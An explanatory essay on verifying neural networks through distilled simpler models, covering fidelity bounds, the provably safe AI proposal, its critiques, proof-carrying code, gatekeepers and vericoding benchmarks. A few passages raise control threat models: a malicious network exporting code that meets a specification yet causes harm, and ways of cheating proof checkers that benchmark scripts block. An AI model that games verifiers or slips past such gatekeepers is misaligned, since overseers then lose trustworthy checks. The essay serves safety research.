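# Checking a neural network through a simpler distilled model

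## What it means to distill a network and check the result

Distillation, in machine learning, means building a second model that reproduces the behaviour of a trained one. Engineers mostly use it to get a small, fast model out of a large, slow one, but it might also help them check what a neural network will do. Nobody can predict a trained network's behaviour on untried inputs by inspecting its insides, and proving facts about it by machine takes a lot of computation. If someone could distill the network into something simpler, such as a decision tree, a short program or a small circuit, they could check the simpler model and apply the result to the network. Whether the result holds for the network depends on how closely the two models match and how "match" is defined.

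A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. In the simplest kind, the feedforward network, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases, often millions or billions of them, until the outputs on example inputs are right. The weights and biases are then fixed, and they determine the output for every possible input, apart from small rounding differences between computers. But training doesn't produce a description of the rule they implement.

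Checking a network also requires a specification, a statement of what the network should do. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) writes a specification as a pair of conditions, $\Phi$ on the input and $\Psi$ on the output. A network $N$ meets it if $\Psi(N(x))$ holds for every input $x$ that satisfies $\Phi(x)$. For an image classifier, $\Phi$ might select all images within a small distance of one photograph, and $\Psi$ might require that the label stay the same. Ordinary testing checks a sample of these inputs, while formal verification, meaning a proof by machine, covers all of them. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes formal verification as NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The same paper reports rapid advances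 in verification tools, so checking a network through a simpler model has to offer some advantage over direct methods that keep improving.

### Cheaper copies and readable copies

We call the trained network the original network and the second model the distillate, though many papers use "teacher" and "student". The technique goes back to 2006, when Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and a colleague compressed a large collection of models into a single small one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave it its present name and popular form. They argued that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how the form could change while the knowledge stayed. They proposed thinking of the knowledge instead as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors", which can remain the same when the form changes.

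Distillation trains a small model on the probabilities that a larger classifier gives to every class, including the wrong ones. The larger network may give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot, and those ratios hold information about how it generalises. A "temperature" setting first flattens the probabilities enough for the small ones to affect training. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities.

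Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the data they used for distilling. The distillate made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on its 1,010 threes. Raising one constant, the bias for the class "3", cut the total to 109 and the errors on threes to 14. A distillate can thus learn a good deal about a kind of input it never trained on and still misclassify some of those inputs because one bias is wrong.

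All of this produces a network that takes less compute to run but is about as hard to interpret as the original. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, treats efficiency and interpretability as separate reasons to distill. For interpretability, the distillate has to belong to a more transparent class of models. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, have been used for this since the 1990s. A distillate may also replace only part of a network. *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, replaces parts of an 18-layer language model with more interpretable components and traces computations through the result. A simple distillate may not exist. Boix-Adserà points out that neural networks can express so many functions that one should not expect an arbitrary network to distill into anything useful, so success has to depend on some structure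 in the trained weights.

### Three uses of a distillate

People most often use a distilled model to replace the original network. They then care how well it does the job, which they can measure directly. It doesn't matter to them whether the model works the way the original did, or even whether it gives the same answers.

A distilled network can be good enough to deploy without closely matching the original, though closer matching may help. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled an image classifier, a ResNet-56, into a second network of identical design. With a small set of distillation data, the copy scored higher on the test set than the original. As they added data, the copy matched the original more closely but became less accurate, so the less faithful copy would have been the better one to deploy. When the original was an ensemble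 of several networks, closer matching went with slightly better accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between matching and improvement on small datasets. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found the correlation between agreement and performance too weak to be statistically significant.

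One can instead keep the original network in service and use the distillate to infer what it does, by proving or observing something about the simple model and concluding that it also holds for the original. This requires the distillate to be faithful, because what is proved about an unfaithful copy may not hold for the original. The inference can also run in the opposite direction. Engineers who test the original, then ship a compressed version and rely on the old tests, also need the two to match. *NeuroDiff* (2020) gives this as a reason to want formal guarantees for compressed networks in safety-critical systems.

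The remaining use is to run both models on the same inputs and have a person review the disagreements. The distilled model can be wrong on some inputs, since the purpose is to find disagreements. It still has to match the original network on most inputs, because a model that differed on a third of them would give reviewers too many disagreements to check. What the disagreements can show about rare inputs depends on which inputs are tested.

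### The two links

The logic of inference from a distillate is short. Write $f$ for the original network, $g$ for the distillate and $X$ for the declared domain, the set of inputs that the claim covers. Suppose that

1. $g$ meets the specification on every input in $X$, and
2. $f(x) = g(x)$ for every input $x$ in $X$.

If a distilled model $g$ gives the same output as $f$ on every input in $X$, and $g$ meets the specification on every input in $X$, then $f$ meets it on $X$ too, because the outputs are equal. This holds for any specification that depends only on inputs and outputs. The argument requires both conditions to hold for every input in the same set.

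Some models can be replaced by simpler ones that agree with them on every input. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe how researchers do this when pruning large collections of decision trees. An optimiser finds a smaller collection that agrees with the full one on a list of inputs. A search then looks for an input where the two disagree, adds it to the list, and the optimiser runs again. When the search proves that no such input is left, the second link holds over the entire input space. Later variants require agreement only in a region where realistic data fall, which allows more pruning but limits the guarantee to that region.

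For neural networks one usually has to settle for a rate. Let inputs come from some distribution, and let $e$ be the fraction on which the two models disagree, so that agreement is $1 - e$. Boix-Adserà defines the error of a distillate as exactly this probability. Then

$$\Pr[f \text{ violates}] \;\le\; \Pr[g \text{ violates}] + e.$$

This holds because if $f$ violates the specification on an input, either $g$ gives the same output and violates it too, or $g$ gives a different output and the input counts toward the fraction $e$.

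Now suppose a proof shows that the distillate never produces a violation, and agreement is 99.9%. The bound is 0 + 0.001, so the original network may still produce 1,000 violations in a million uses. This bound cannot be improved without further information, since every disagreement could be a violation. More work on the proof would not help, because the first term is already zero. Lowering the bound to one violation in a million uses would require 99.9999% agreement.

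The measured disagreement rate also applies only to the distribution of inputs used to measure it. If real use makes some inputs up to four times as likely as they were in the measurement, the disagreement rate can be up to four times as high, or 4,000 in a million instead of 1,000. If users can send inputs that the measurement could never have produced, the measured rate gives no bound. An attacker who deliberately chooses inputs is the extreme case of this change in distribution.

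Hsu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization bounds via distillation*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about classifiers, where a violation is a wrong label. They noted that people who distill a network usually discard the original, and they wanted to use the simple network's good properties to prove guarantees about the original. In their starting inequality, the original network's error rate is at most twice the average distance between the two models' probabilities, plus twice the average amount by which the distillate's probability for the right label falls short of 1. The factor of 2 appears because a network that picks a wrong label gives the right one a probability of at most a half. They measure the distance on artificially varied inputs, so their theorem includes the ratio between the distributions of real and varied inputs as an explicit multiplier.

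In one reported experiment with a small image classifier, standard theory bounded the gap between training and test error by about $10^{15}$, while the observed gap was about 0.1. Distilling the network hardly changed its outputs but lowered the bounds by a factor of roughly $10^{10}$. That would leave a bound near $10^5$, and a bound on an error rate is informative only below 1. The argument is sound, but the bound it gives for a real network can still be too large to guarantee anything.

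When the distillate is itself a network trained to match the original, $e$ can be very small in an easy case. Stanton and colleagues trained a LeNet-5, an old and small design, on 200 handwritten digits and distilled it into an identical network with several hundred thousand extra images. The two agreed on over 99% of test inputs. Agreement was far lower for the ResNet-56 on photographs in 100 classes, even though the copy had the same design as the original and so could have matched it perfectly. Stanton and colleagues attributed much of this gap to optimisation, because training did not find the matching weights even on the data it used. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* also found that agreement always fell short of 100%. A distillate produced by training alone will therefore normally leave a second term in the bound, often a large one.

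### Outputs that are close enough

Many networks output quantities, such as a steering angle, and two different models will almost never produce exactly equal ones. The argument doesn't require exact equality, however. If the outputs of $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $d$ on every input in the domain, and every output of $g$ is more than $d$ away from anything the specification forbids, then $f$ never produces a forbidden output on that domain.

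Suppose a controller must never command more than 10 degrees. If the distillate never goes above 9.2 and its output differs from the original network's by at most 0.5, the original never goes above 9.7 and is safe. If the difference could be 1.0, the original might reach 10.2, so this argument couldn't prove it safe, though it might still be. The same reasoning applies to labels. If no class score differs between the models by more than $d$, and the distillate's top score beats every other by more than $2d$, both models choose the same label.

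Finding $d$ takes the most work. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) defines $d$ as the largest difference between the two networks' outputs over an input set, and computes it by building a merged network. The two networks run side by side on the same input, the shallower one gets extra layers that pass its values along unchanged, and a final layer subtracts one output from the other. A tool that bounds a network's possible outputs can then bound the difference. The paper applies this method to the networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and uses compressed versions to speed up verification. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) replaces a neural network controller with a reduced network and accounts for the original's behaviour by using an over-estimate of the difference between their outputs. An over-estimate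 is safe because it can only make the conclusion more cautious.

The merged network contains the original, so bounding $d$ still requires analysing the complicated system once, although the same bound can then be reused for many specifications on the same inputs. *NeuroDiff* bounds the differences between the neurons of the two networks as well as the range of each neuron. This suits a compressed network whose neurons correspond to those of the original, but not a decision tree, which has no neurons to pair with them.

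### Faithful in what

So far, "match" has meant matching outputs. The essay *how far can observation take us* calls a part of a network observationally faithful over a domain if it gives the same output as the full model on every input in that domain. The two links require only this faithfulness in outputs.

To be faithful in mechanism, the distillate must also reach its outputs by the same internal steps as the original network. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, illustrates this with sorting. Many algorithms produce the same sorted list, so the list alone doesn't show which one is running. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* builds a small logical model with known workings and trains a replacement of the kind used in *Circuit Tracing*. The replacement could match the model's behaviour while turning a multi-step computation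 into a sum of one-step shortcuts.

Whether the distilled model needs to match the network's outputs or its mechanism depends on the claim being checked. "This controller never commands more than 10 degrees on these inputs" is a claim about outputs, so a distilled model that works entirely differently inside can support it. But even perfect agreement on outputs would not establish that "this network rejects the application because of the applicant's income", since that claim is about mechanism. Mechanism also matters if one hopes the match will hold outside the declared domain, because two procedures that agree on one set of inputs may differ on another.

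In 2019, someone asked Gabriel Goh, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI, whether a "faithful" translation of a network into readable code had to behave identically to the original. Goh offered a looser standard. He replied that faithfulness lies on a spectrum and that rounding in computer arithmetic makes identical behavior nearly impossible. His working definition was an interpretable network that could serve as a drop-in replacement for the original with no loss of final accuracy, though he added that his group did not want mere approximations.

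Unchanged accuracy, though, is a much weaker test than the two links require, because it compares each model with the correct labels, not with the other model. If two classifiers are each right 95% of the time but never err on the same input, they disagree on 10% of inputs. The bound then allows 100,000 violations in a million uses, even if the proof about the distillate is flawless. Vidal and Ferry cite work that found high rates of disagreement among equally accurate classifiers.

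High agreement can also mislead, because two models can agree on many inputs just by both being accurate. Stanton and colleagues note that two independently trained models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs. They therefore also measured how well a model distilled from a different teacher agreed with the original teacher, to see how much of the match was due to accuracy alone.

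Goh's rounding problem is easier to deal with, since the margin argument allows for small numerical differences. A more serious problem is that his definition lets one remove any weights that don't affect final accuracy, and a behaviour that appears on one input in a million has no visible effect on it. Someone could remove the weights that produce such a behaviour, and the replacement would still pass the test. A proof that the replacement never misbehaves would then be true only of the replacement.

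## The proposal to extract a network's knowledge into verified code

The most ambitious plan for using a distillate is in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. They proposed training a neural network on a task, extracting what it has learned into ordinary code, proving that the code meets a specification, and then running only the code. They had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They wanted a guarantee that would hold even against a malicious system, and they reasoned that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

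Tegmark and Omohundro want computers to run proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that it meets certain specifications, and a simple checker can confirm the proof. To produce such a program, someone has to discover the algorithm, write the specification, write the code and prove that the code meets the specification. Machine learning already beats people at discovering algorithms for many tasks, such as translation. They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. Writing the code and the proof is the hard part. Programmers built an operating system kernel, seL4, and proved properties of it, but this took enormous effort, and the plan depends on AI doing such work quickly and at scale.

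The resulting programs would generally not be neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro call this part of their vision controversial, and explain that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy formal verification.

Running only the code changes which of the two links from the previous section matter, because nobody has to show that the code matches a network that never runs. A mistake in extraction makes the code less useful but doesn't make the proof false. The value of the proof then depends on how much the specification covers. For addition, "the output equals the sum of the inputs" covers everything the program should do, but nobody can write an equally complete specification for labelling photographs. A proof about a photograph labeller might show only that a slight change in brightness never changes the label. Confidence that the labels are right would still have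 to come from tests or from agreement with the network.

Researchers have suggested two ways to get the code. The first is for a language model to write it directly, much as a physicist who can predict how a ball will fall can also write down the equations. Tegmark and Omohundro noted that humans are the only species that can do this fairly well, so an AI may have to reach human level before it can turn its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late. The second is for another AI with full access to the network's weights to work out the algorithm, which amounts to automated mechanistic interpretability. *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* describes this version as a division of labour between an "AI learner" and an "AI neuroscientist". In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) reported one small success, in which an automated tool turned a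 network trained on binary addition into provably correct Python.

Tegmark and Omohundro also suggested a benchmark for extraction. Someone writes an algorithm such as Quicksort, trains a network on unsorted lists and their sorted versions, and gives researchers only the network. The researchers then have to recover the algorithm or an equivalent one. This would measure how good the extraction tools are, but every task would already have a known short program, so the benchmark couldn't show whether short programs exist for the tasks that people can do only with neural networks.

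### Why a short program might exist

The main argument for expecting such code to exist is about how networks learn. A network's output changes smoothly as its weights change, so training can repeatedly calculate and make small adjustments to the weights that reduce the error. A search through Python programs has no such guidance, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that networks are powerful because they are differentiable, which makes this kind of training possible, and not because they are inscrutable. Once training has found a good algorithm, conventional software should be able to run it just as efficiently.

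This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a capable system has to be opaque. But it explains how training finds an algorithm, and explains little about how long that algorithm would be when written out. Training rewards low error, so if a network can lower its error by storing a million small special cases in its weights, training will push it to do so. A program that reproduced the result would need those special cases too.

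A few hundred lines of code and a file of weights can always reproduce a network's output on every input by doing the same arithmetic. But that program is just as hard to check as the network. So the claim has to be that a much shorter or better structured program does nearly the same job.

Boix-Adserà's warning about arbitrary networks applies here, as a counting argument shows. A function that takes 20 yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of inputs, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ such functions. There are fewer than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ programs shorter than a million bits. Even if each computed a different function, they would cover less than one function in $2^{48{,}576}$. So almost none of the functions has a program even 5% shorter than a complete table of its answers.

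Networks learn from highly structured data, so the functions they learn aren't random. Tegmark and Omohundro also point out that language models share recurring circuits and can sometimes be broken into modules. This gives some reason to hope that trained networks have short equivalents, but whether a particular network has one is an empirical question.

Structure may matter as much as length, because a long program can be easy to verify if its parts can be verified separately. Tegmark and Omohundro make this point about proof search. A blind search for a proof of $2n$ binary symbols has $2^{2n}$ candidates, but only $2^n + 2^n$ if the proof splits into two independent halves. With $n = 20$, that is about two million candidates instead of a trillion. An extracted program would get this benefit only if it split into parts that barely depend on each other, and ordinary training does not require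 a network to have such parts.

Arithmetic is close to the best case for extraction because everyone agrees on what a sum is, and a rule that fits on a page handles numbers of any length. Nobody has a comparable definition of a picture of a dog. The pixels vary with the breed, the angle, the light and anything blocking the view, and a classifier may combine thousands of weak cues. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that learned translators and image generators outperform anything that people know how to code. Human programmers' failure to match them could mean that good short programs for these tasks are hard to find, or that none exist.

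The evidence that conventional code might even outperform neural networks also comes from an easy case. The proposal cites work in which neural networks did worse than traditional methods at low-dimensional interpolation, or filling in values between known points of a function with few inputs. By comparison, a network that processes small colour photographs, 224 pixels square, has 150,528 inputs.

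Tegmark gave another reason for optimism in his 2023 talk, predicting that the vast majority of the roughly one trillion parameters in a large language model would turn out to store facts. Researchers could separate these from the much smaller part that holds algorithms, and would then need to prove things only about the algorithms. He mentioned that his group had found a map of the world stored in Llama 2, a language model from Meta. That shows that a network can hold facts in a recognisable form, but not what share of its parameters they take up. Even if facts took up 99% of a trillion parameters, the other 1% would still be ten billion. Also, a proof that a program looks up the right database entry wouldn't show that the entry is true.

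### Earlier versions of the idea

The goal of understanding a network well enough to vouch for it predates this proposal. Around 2020 Daniel Filan, then a PhD student, argued that developers should be able to tell before deployment whether a system could cause human extinction and whether it might try to. He wanted them to understand the algorithm inside the network, including how it would behave on untested inputs, and he hoped that training could favour networks that are easy to understand with little loss of performance.

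Filan didn't want a machine learning system to do the interpreting unless someone had already made that system transparent and verified it. Tegmark and Omohundro can be less strict, because a checked proof is valid no matter who or what produced it. An explanation of how a network works comes with no such proof, so its reader has to trust the explainer.

Critics of Filan's plan mostly doubted that anyone could afford it. One roughly estimated that training an image classifier cost about \$50, while understanding one had taken researchers perhaps ten person-years. At \$250,000 a year, that comes to \$2.5 million, or 50,000 times the training cost. Filan agreed that even a factor of 100 was probably too expensive, but he expected later efforts to cost less because researchers had learned what to look for. (Tegmark and Omohundro would have AI do the work, which changes this estimate if the AI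 is good enough.) Another critic expected that a highly capable network, translated into pseudocode, would have so many interacting modules that no team of people could follow it. Filan thought that training might be able to prevent this, but he admitted that it might be impossible to extract the necessary information from a typical network in a reasonable time.

One paper Filan cited described training networks so that small decision trees could represent them. A critic in the same debate noted that on a speech task, recognising one class of sounds, the network scored about 0.95 and the tree about 0.75, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Filan answered that this was the first paper of its kind. He also thought that planning was much more likely than image recognition to involve crisp algorithms. If so, extraction would be easiest for the abilities that worry safety researchers most.

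Other alignment researchers suggested rebuilding a network piece by piece. Interpretability tools would first describe what each component does. Engineers would then train a small model for each description to imitate a person carrying it out: one model might recognise edges, and another might infer a car from the positions of wheels and windows. Together the small models would form a replacement for the network, with each part trained to match its description. A small first experiment would replace the curve detectors in a well-understood vision model with human judgements and measure how much accuracy falls on about a hundred images.

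The difficulty is choosing how big the components should be. If each one does something tiny, such as checking whether two signals are both on, the replacement keeps its performance but nobody learns what the whole system is doing. If the components are large, people can follow the design, but they can't describe each part accurately enough to preserve performance. The assembled system would also take a lot of compute to run, so the final step of the proposal is to distill it into a single large network. This step assumes that training can produce a perfect copy, which is the same assumption as the second link, and the experiments by Stanton and colleagues are evidence against it.

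### The extractable share

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro worried that only a very capable AI could put its own knowledge into code. Tegmark (2025) found the same idea encouraging in *Provably Safe AI*, a November talk that shares its title with his earlier one. He conjectured that "the extractable fraction of the knowledge of a neural network grows with intelligence". He expects systems to become very good at analysing what they know and exporting it as provably safe code as they approach superintelligence.

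He supported this with the analogy that cats can't code, while people can put a modest fraction of what they know into Python and other languages, but he gave no measurement of the extractable fraction. He also reported results on "vericoding", in which a language model writes code and a proof from a formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates from 27% to 82%, depending on the programming language.

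The vericoding scores measure a different part of the plan, writing verified code from a specification that someone has already written. A model could solve every task and still be unable to export anything it had learned about faces or speech. The tasks are also small and self-contained, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that they don't fully capture the reasoning that real verified software requires.

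The analogy rests on two data points from different species, and the human one is mixed, since people have exported much of their knowledge of physics but very little of their ability to recognise a face. The fraction of knowledge that can be exported can also fall while the amount grows. Suppose one system can export 10 of the 100 things it knows, and a more capable one can export 50 of 1,000. The amount is five times larger, but the fraction has dropped from 10% to 5%. The fraction probably matters more for safety, because a company whose verified code offers a twentieth of what its network can do will be tempted to run the network instead.

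Researchers could test the conjecture by taking a series of increasingly capable models and having each export its knowledge of the same tasks, including perceptual ones, into code. They could then measure how much of each model's own performance the code retains. If that share rose steadily with capability, it would be real evidence for the conjecture. We can't infer much about this trend from cats and humans.

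If the conjecture is true, extraction would work best on the most capable networks, but someone would have to train those networks and run them long enough to extract the code before any proof existed. A malicious network could also export code that satisfies the specification but causes harm that the specification doesn't rule out.

Tegmark still describes self-export as a goal. In a September talk, *Neural network interpretability*, Tegmark (2026) called it the ultimate interpretability challenge and suggested that recent progress in AI-powered formal verification could help.

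### Whether anyone can specify harm

Even if extraction works perfectly, someone still has to write down what the code must not do. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification was very unlikely to give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, because proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, where the threats are. One of his examples was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to establish that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

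The problem is worse in biology. Dickson argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the prediction would also need detailed data on the body's initial state. Anyone who received a proof about a DNA synthesis machine would still have to check that the physical machine matched the one described in the proof.

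Software has the same problem on a smaller scale. One can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in a stranger's database server, because the specification would have to describe all the other software the program might reach.

Tegmark and Omohundro consider whether it is premature to work on provable safety before anyone can formally specify "Don't harm humans". They answer that easy specifications can already bring large gains, especially in cybersecurity, where one can state precisely that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. This is a reasonable defence of formal verification but a weaker defence of extraction, because nobody needs a neural network to learn how to check a password. Most tasks that do need one, such as translation and conversation, have no complete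 specification.

On DNA, Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board, not a machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make any others. That specification is about strings of letters, so it needs no model of the human body.

He also disputed that proofs about physical systems require simulation. For a weight on an ideal spring, one can prove that the total energy never changes, and so that the weight will always stay within a certain distance, without calculating its path. A sceptic answered that complex cognitive systems built from neural networks are very unlikely to obey such neat laws. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but thought one could still constrain them and prove that they stay within the constraints.

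Tegmark and Omohundro argue more generally that safety without a proof is an illusion. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful adversary may find it. This is correct for a formal model of a computer, since one could in principle check every state. But 300 bits of memory allow about $10^{90}$ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the property holds, a proof must exist, but it may be far too long for anyone to find or store. Similarly, the program that must exist may be no simpler than the network.

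Both men also co-authored a broader position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposed combining a formal model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks an AI's outputs against both. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that this only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world.

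*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that every such guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model can be vague as long as it is right. For example, a model can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact value. Similarly, an over-estimate of the difference between two networks' outputs limits that difference without giving its exact size. The guarantee may also be a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that a component exceeds 15 degrees. A monitor can check the system as it runs and switch to a conservative backup when the data depart from the model.

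This approach suits quantities that have a known safe range, but it is much less clear whether it extends to people. A commenter on the same essay asked how anyone would produce a cautious model of human psychology, or write a specification that forbids an AI from exploiting that psychology. The essay's example of a successful simplified model also lacks a guarantee. For its table-tennis robot, Google DeepMind represented the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but the simplification had no certified error bound.

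### Checking the answers instead

Researchers can prove bounds on the behaviour of simpler networks, but Omohundro has agreed with critics that this approach isn't likely to be practical for transformers, the design behind today's large language models. If so, any proofs will have to be about something other than the network's weights, which is a point in favour of extraction.

He went on to emphasise a different remedy, a "gatekeeper" between the network and the world, which doesn't need extraction. The network can find a solution by any method, but it has to supply a proof that the solution meets the specification, and the gatekeeper blocks any solution whose proof fails. Nobody has to know how the network found the solution, so it doesn't matter whether a short program could replace the network. The specification matters as much as before, and the powerful network stays in use, which Tegmark's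 version of the plan was meant to avoid.

The concession about transformers may become outdated. *GSAI Seminar May 2026* (Lummis, 2026) announced a talk by Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois on a new class of efficient formal verification methods for frontier AI systems. The announcement isn't evidence of how much these methods can prove about a large model. If they can prove the properties people care about, there will be less reason to replace the model with code.

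Omohundro has made a more modest claim about extraction than Tegmark's conjecture. He thinks researchers can often distill a capable system's behaviour on a particular task into simple code with provable properties. They can test that claim one task at a time, without waiting for superintelligence.

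## Why checking an answer can be easier than finding it

Running only verified code, or putting a gatekeeper in front of a network, is practical only if checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. Many problems have this property. For example, someone looking for the two primes whose product is 8,633 by trying the primes in order needs 24 divisions, from 2 up to 89, which goes into 8,633 exactly 97 times. Anyone given the answer can check it with one multiplication.

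The gap grows quickly with size. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes the same problem for two primes of 1,000 digits each. Multiplying them by the school method takes about a million single-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes in a split second. Recovering the primes from their product by trial division could take more than $10^{996}$ divisions. Faster methods exist, but no known method is practical on today's computers for numbers this large, although nobody has proved that factoring has to be slow. Much of the internet's security depends on large numbers being hard to factor.

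The two primes are a certificate, because they let people confirm an answer that they couldn't have found. Some checks need no certificate but accept a small chance of error. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found one for multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers here. Someone claims that $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, each with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Working out the product in the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications. Freivalds instead picks a random list $r$ of $n$ zeros and ones and tests whether

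$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes $n^2$ multiplications, and the test does this three times. For $n = 1{,}000$, that is three million multiplications instead of a billion.

A small example shows how the test can miss an error. Let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. With $r = (1, 1)$, the left side is $(41, 93)$ and the right side is $(41, 94)$, so the test catches the error. With $r = (1, 0)$, both sides are $(19, 43)$, because the column with the wrong entry is multiplied by zero. The test catches the error for two of the four possible lists $r$.

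For any wrong $C$, at least half of the possible lists $r$ make the two sides differ. If an entry of $C$ is wrong, changing the position in $r$ that multiplies its column from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so at most one of the two values can make them agree. The chance that twenty rounds with fresh random lists all miss an error is therefore at most 1 in $2^{20}$, about one in a million. Twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications, still about 17 times fewer than computing the product.

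Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so a test like this could help confirm that someone else's computer had run a network correctly. It wouldn't show whether the outputs were safe, because that takes a proof about the network's behaviour.

### Proofs and proof-carrying code

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A blind search for a 1,000-bit proof has about $10^{301}$ candidates. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates but adds only one bit for the checker to read.

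Tegmark and Omohundro give Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics, as an example. Its checker is about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. It can check any proof in standard set theory, which covers mainstream mathematics. Each step of a Metamath proof names an axiom, an assumption or an earlier theorem. The checker substitutes the right symbols and compares the result with what the step requires, so it needs no mathematical insight.

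In his November 2025 talk, Tegmark compared this to looking for a needle in a haystack, where recognising the needle is much easier than finding it. He said people could trust code and a proof that were both too long for them to read, as long as they trusted the checker's 300 lines. AI systems also don't search blindly. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 2022 system from Meta that found proofs for 82.6% of Metamath theorems. Better search doesn't make the checker more complicated.

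With proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program must find a proof that the program obeys the recipient's published safety policy. The recipient's computer works out from the program what the proof has to establish, then checks that the proof establishes it. If someone alters the program on the way, the old proof will usually fail, but if it still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy. Early uses proved modest properties such as type safety, which among other things stops a program from treating an ordinary number as a memory address.

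Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, extends the idea to programs that contain a neural network. In her deliberately simple example, a network controls the acceleration of a car that is closing on another car ahead. If the closing speed is $v$ and the brakes slow the car at a rate $B$, the car needs a gap of more than $v^2/2B$ to avoid a collision. For a closing speed of 10 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, this distance is 10 metres. One proof has to show that the network brakes at least that hard whenever the gap exceeds this distance. Another connects the network's numbers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, with real speeds and distances. The rest of the proof uses ordinary mechanics to show that the cars never collide. The proof about the network is the hard part and needs a specialised tool.

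### How often language models succeed

Vericoding tests whether AI can do the search when the program is conventional code. Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 formal specifications, of which 10,868 passed their quality checks. The model receives a file with the specification, any definitions it depends on, and gaps where the code and the proof should go. In the main experiments, the model gets no plain-language description. One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of bits. If both inputs contain only zeros and ones, the result must too, and its value must equal the sum of the input values.

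To succeed, the model has to fill the gaps so that the language's own checker accepts the whole file. The model can't edit the specification. Before the checker runs, a script rejects known ways of cheating, such as a command that makes the checker assume the proof is complete. If the checker finds errors, the model gets them and tries again, usually for up to five attempts. These are the success rates on more than 2,000 tasks in each language.

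| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 44.2% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The rates Tegmark gave in his talk are pooled across models, so someone using a single model can expect lower rates. He also cited a rise from 68% to 96% in a year on the easier task of proving that existing code is correct. The 96% is also pooled, but the 68% is one model's score. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%, which is still a large gain. These results are from September 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

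Dafny and Verus pass many of the details of a proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to write out more of the steps. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models did worse in Lean partly because their Lean training was mostly on mathematical theorems. In all three languages, models wrote the code easily but struggled with the proofs. The hardest group of tasks was arithmetic on very large numbers, where even the pooled success rates were 48% for Dafny, 13% for Lean and 5% for Verus.

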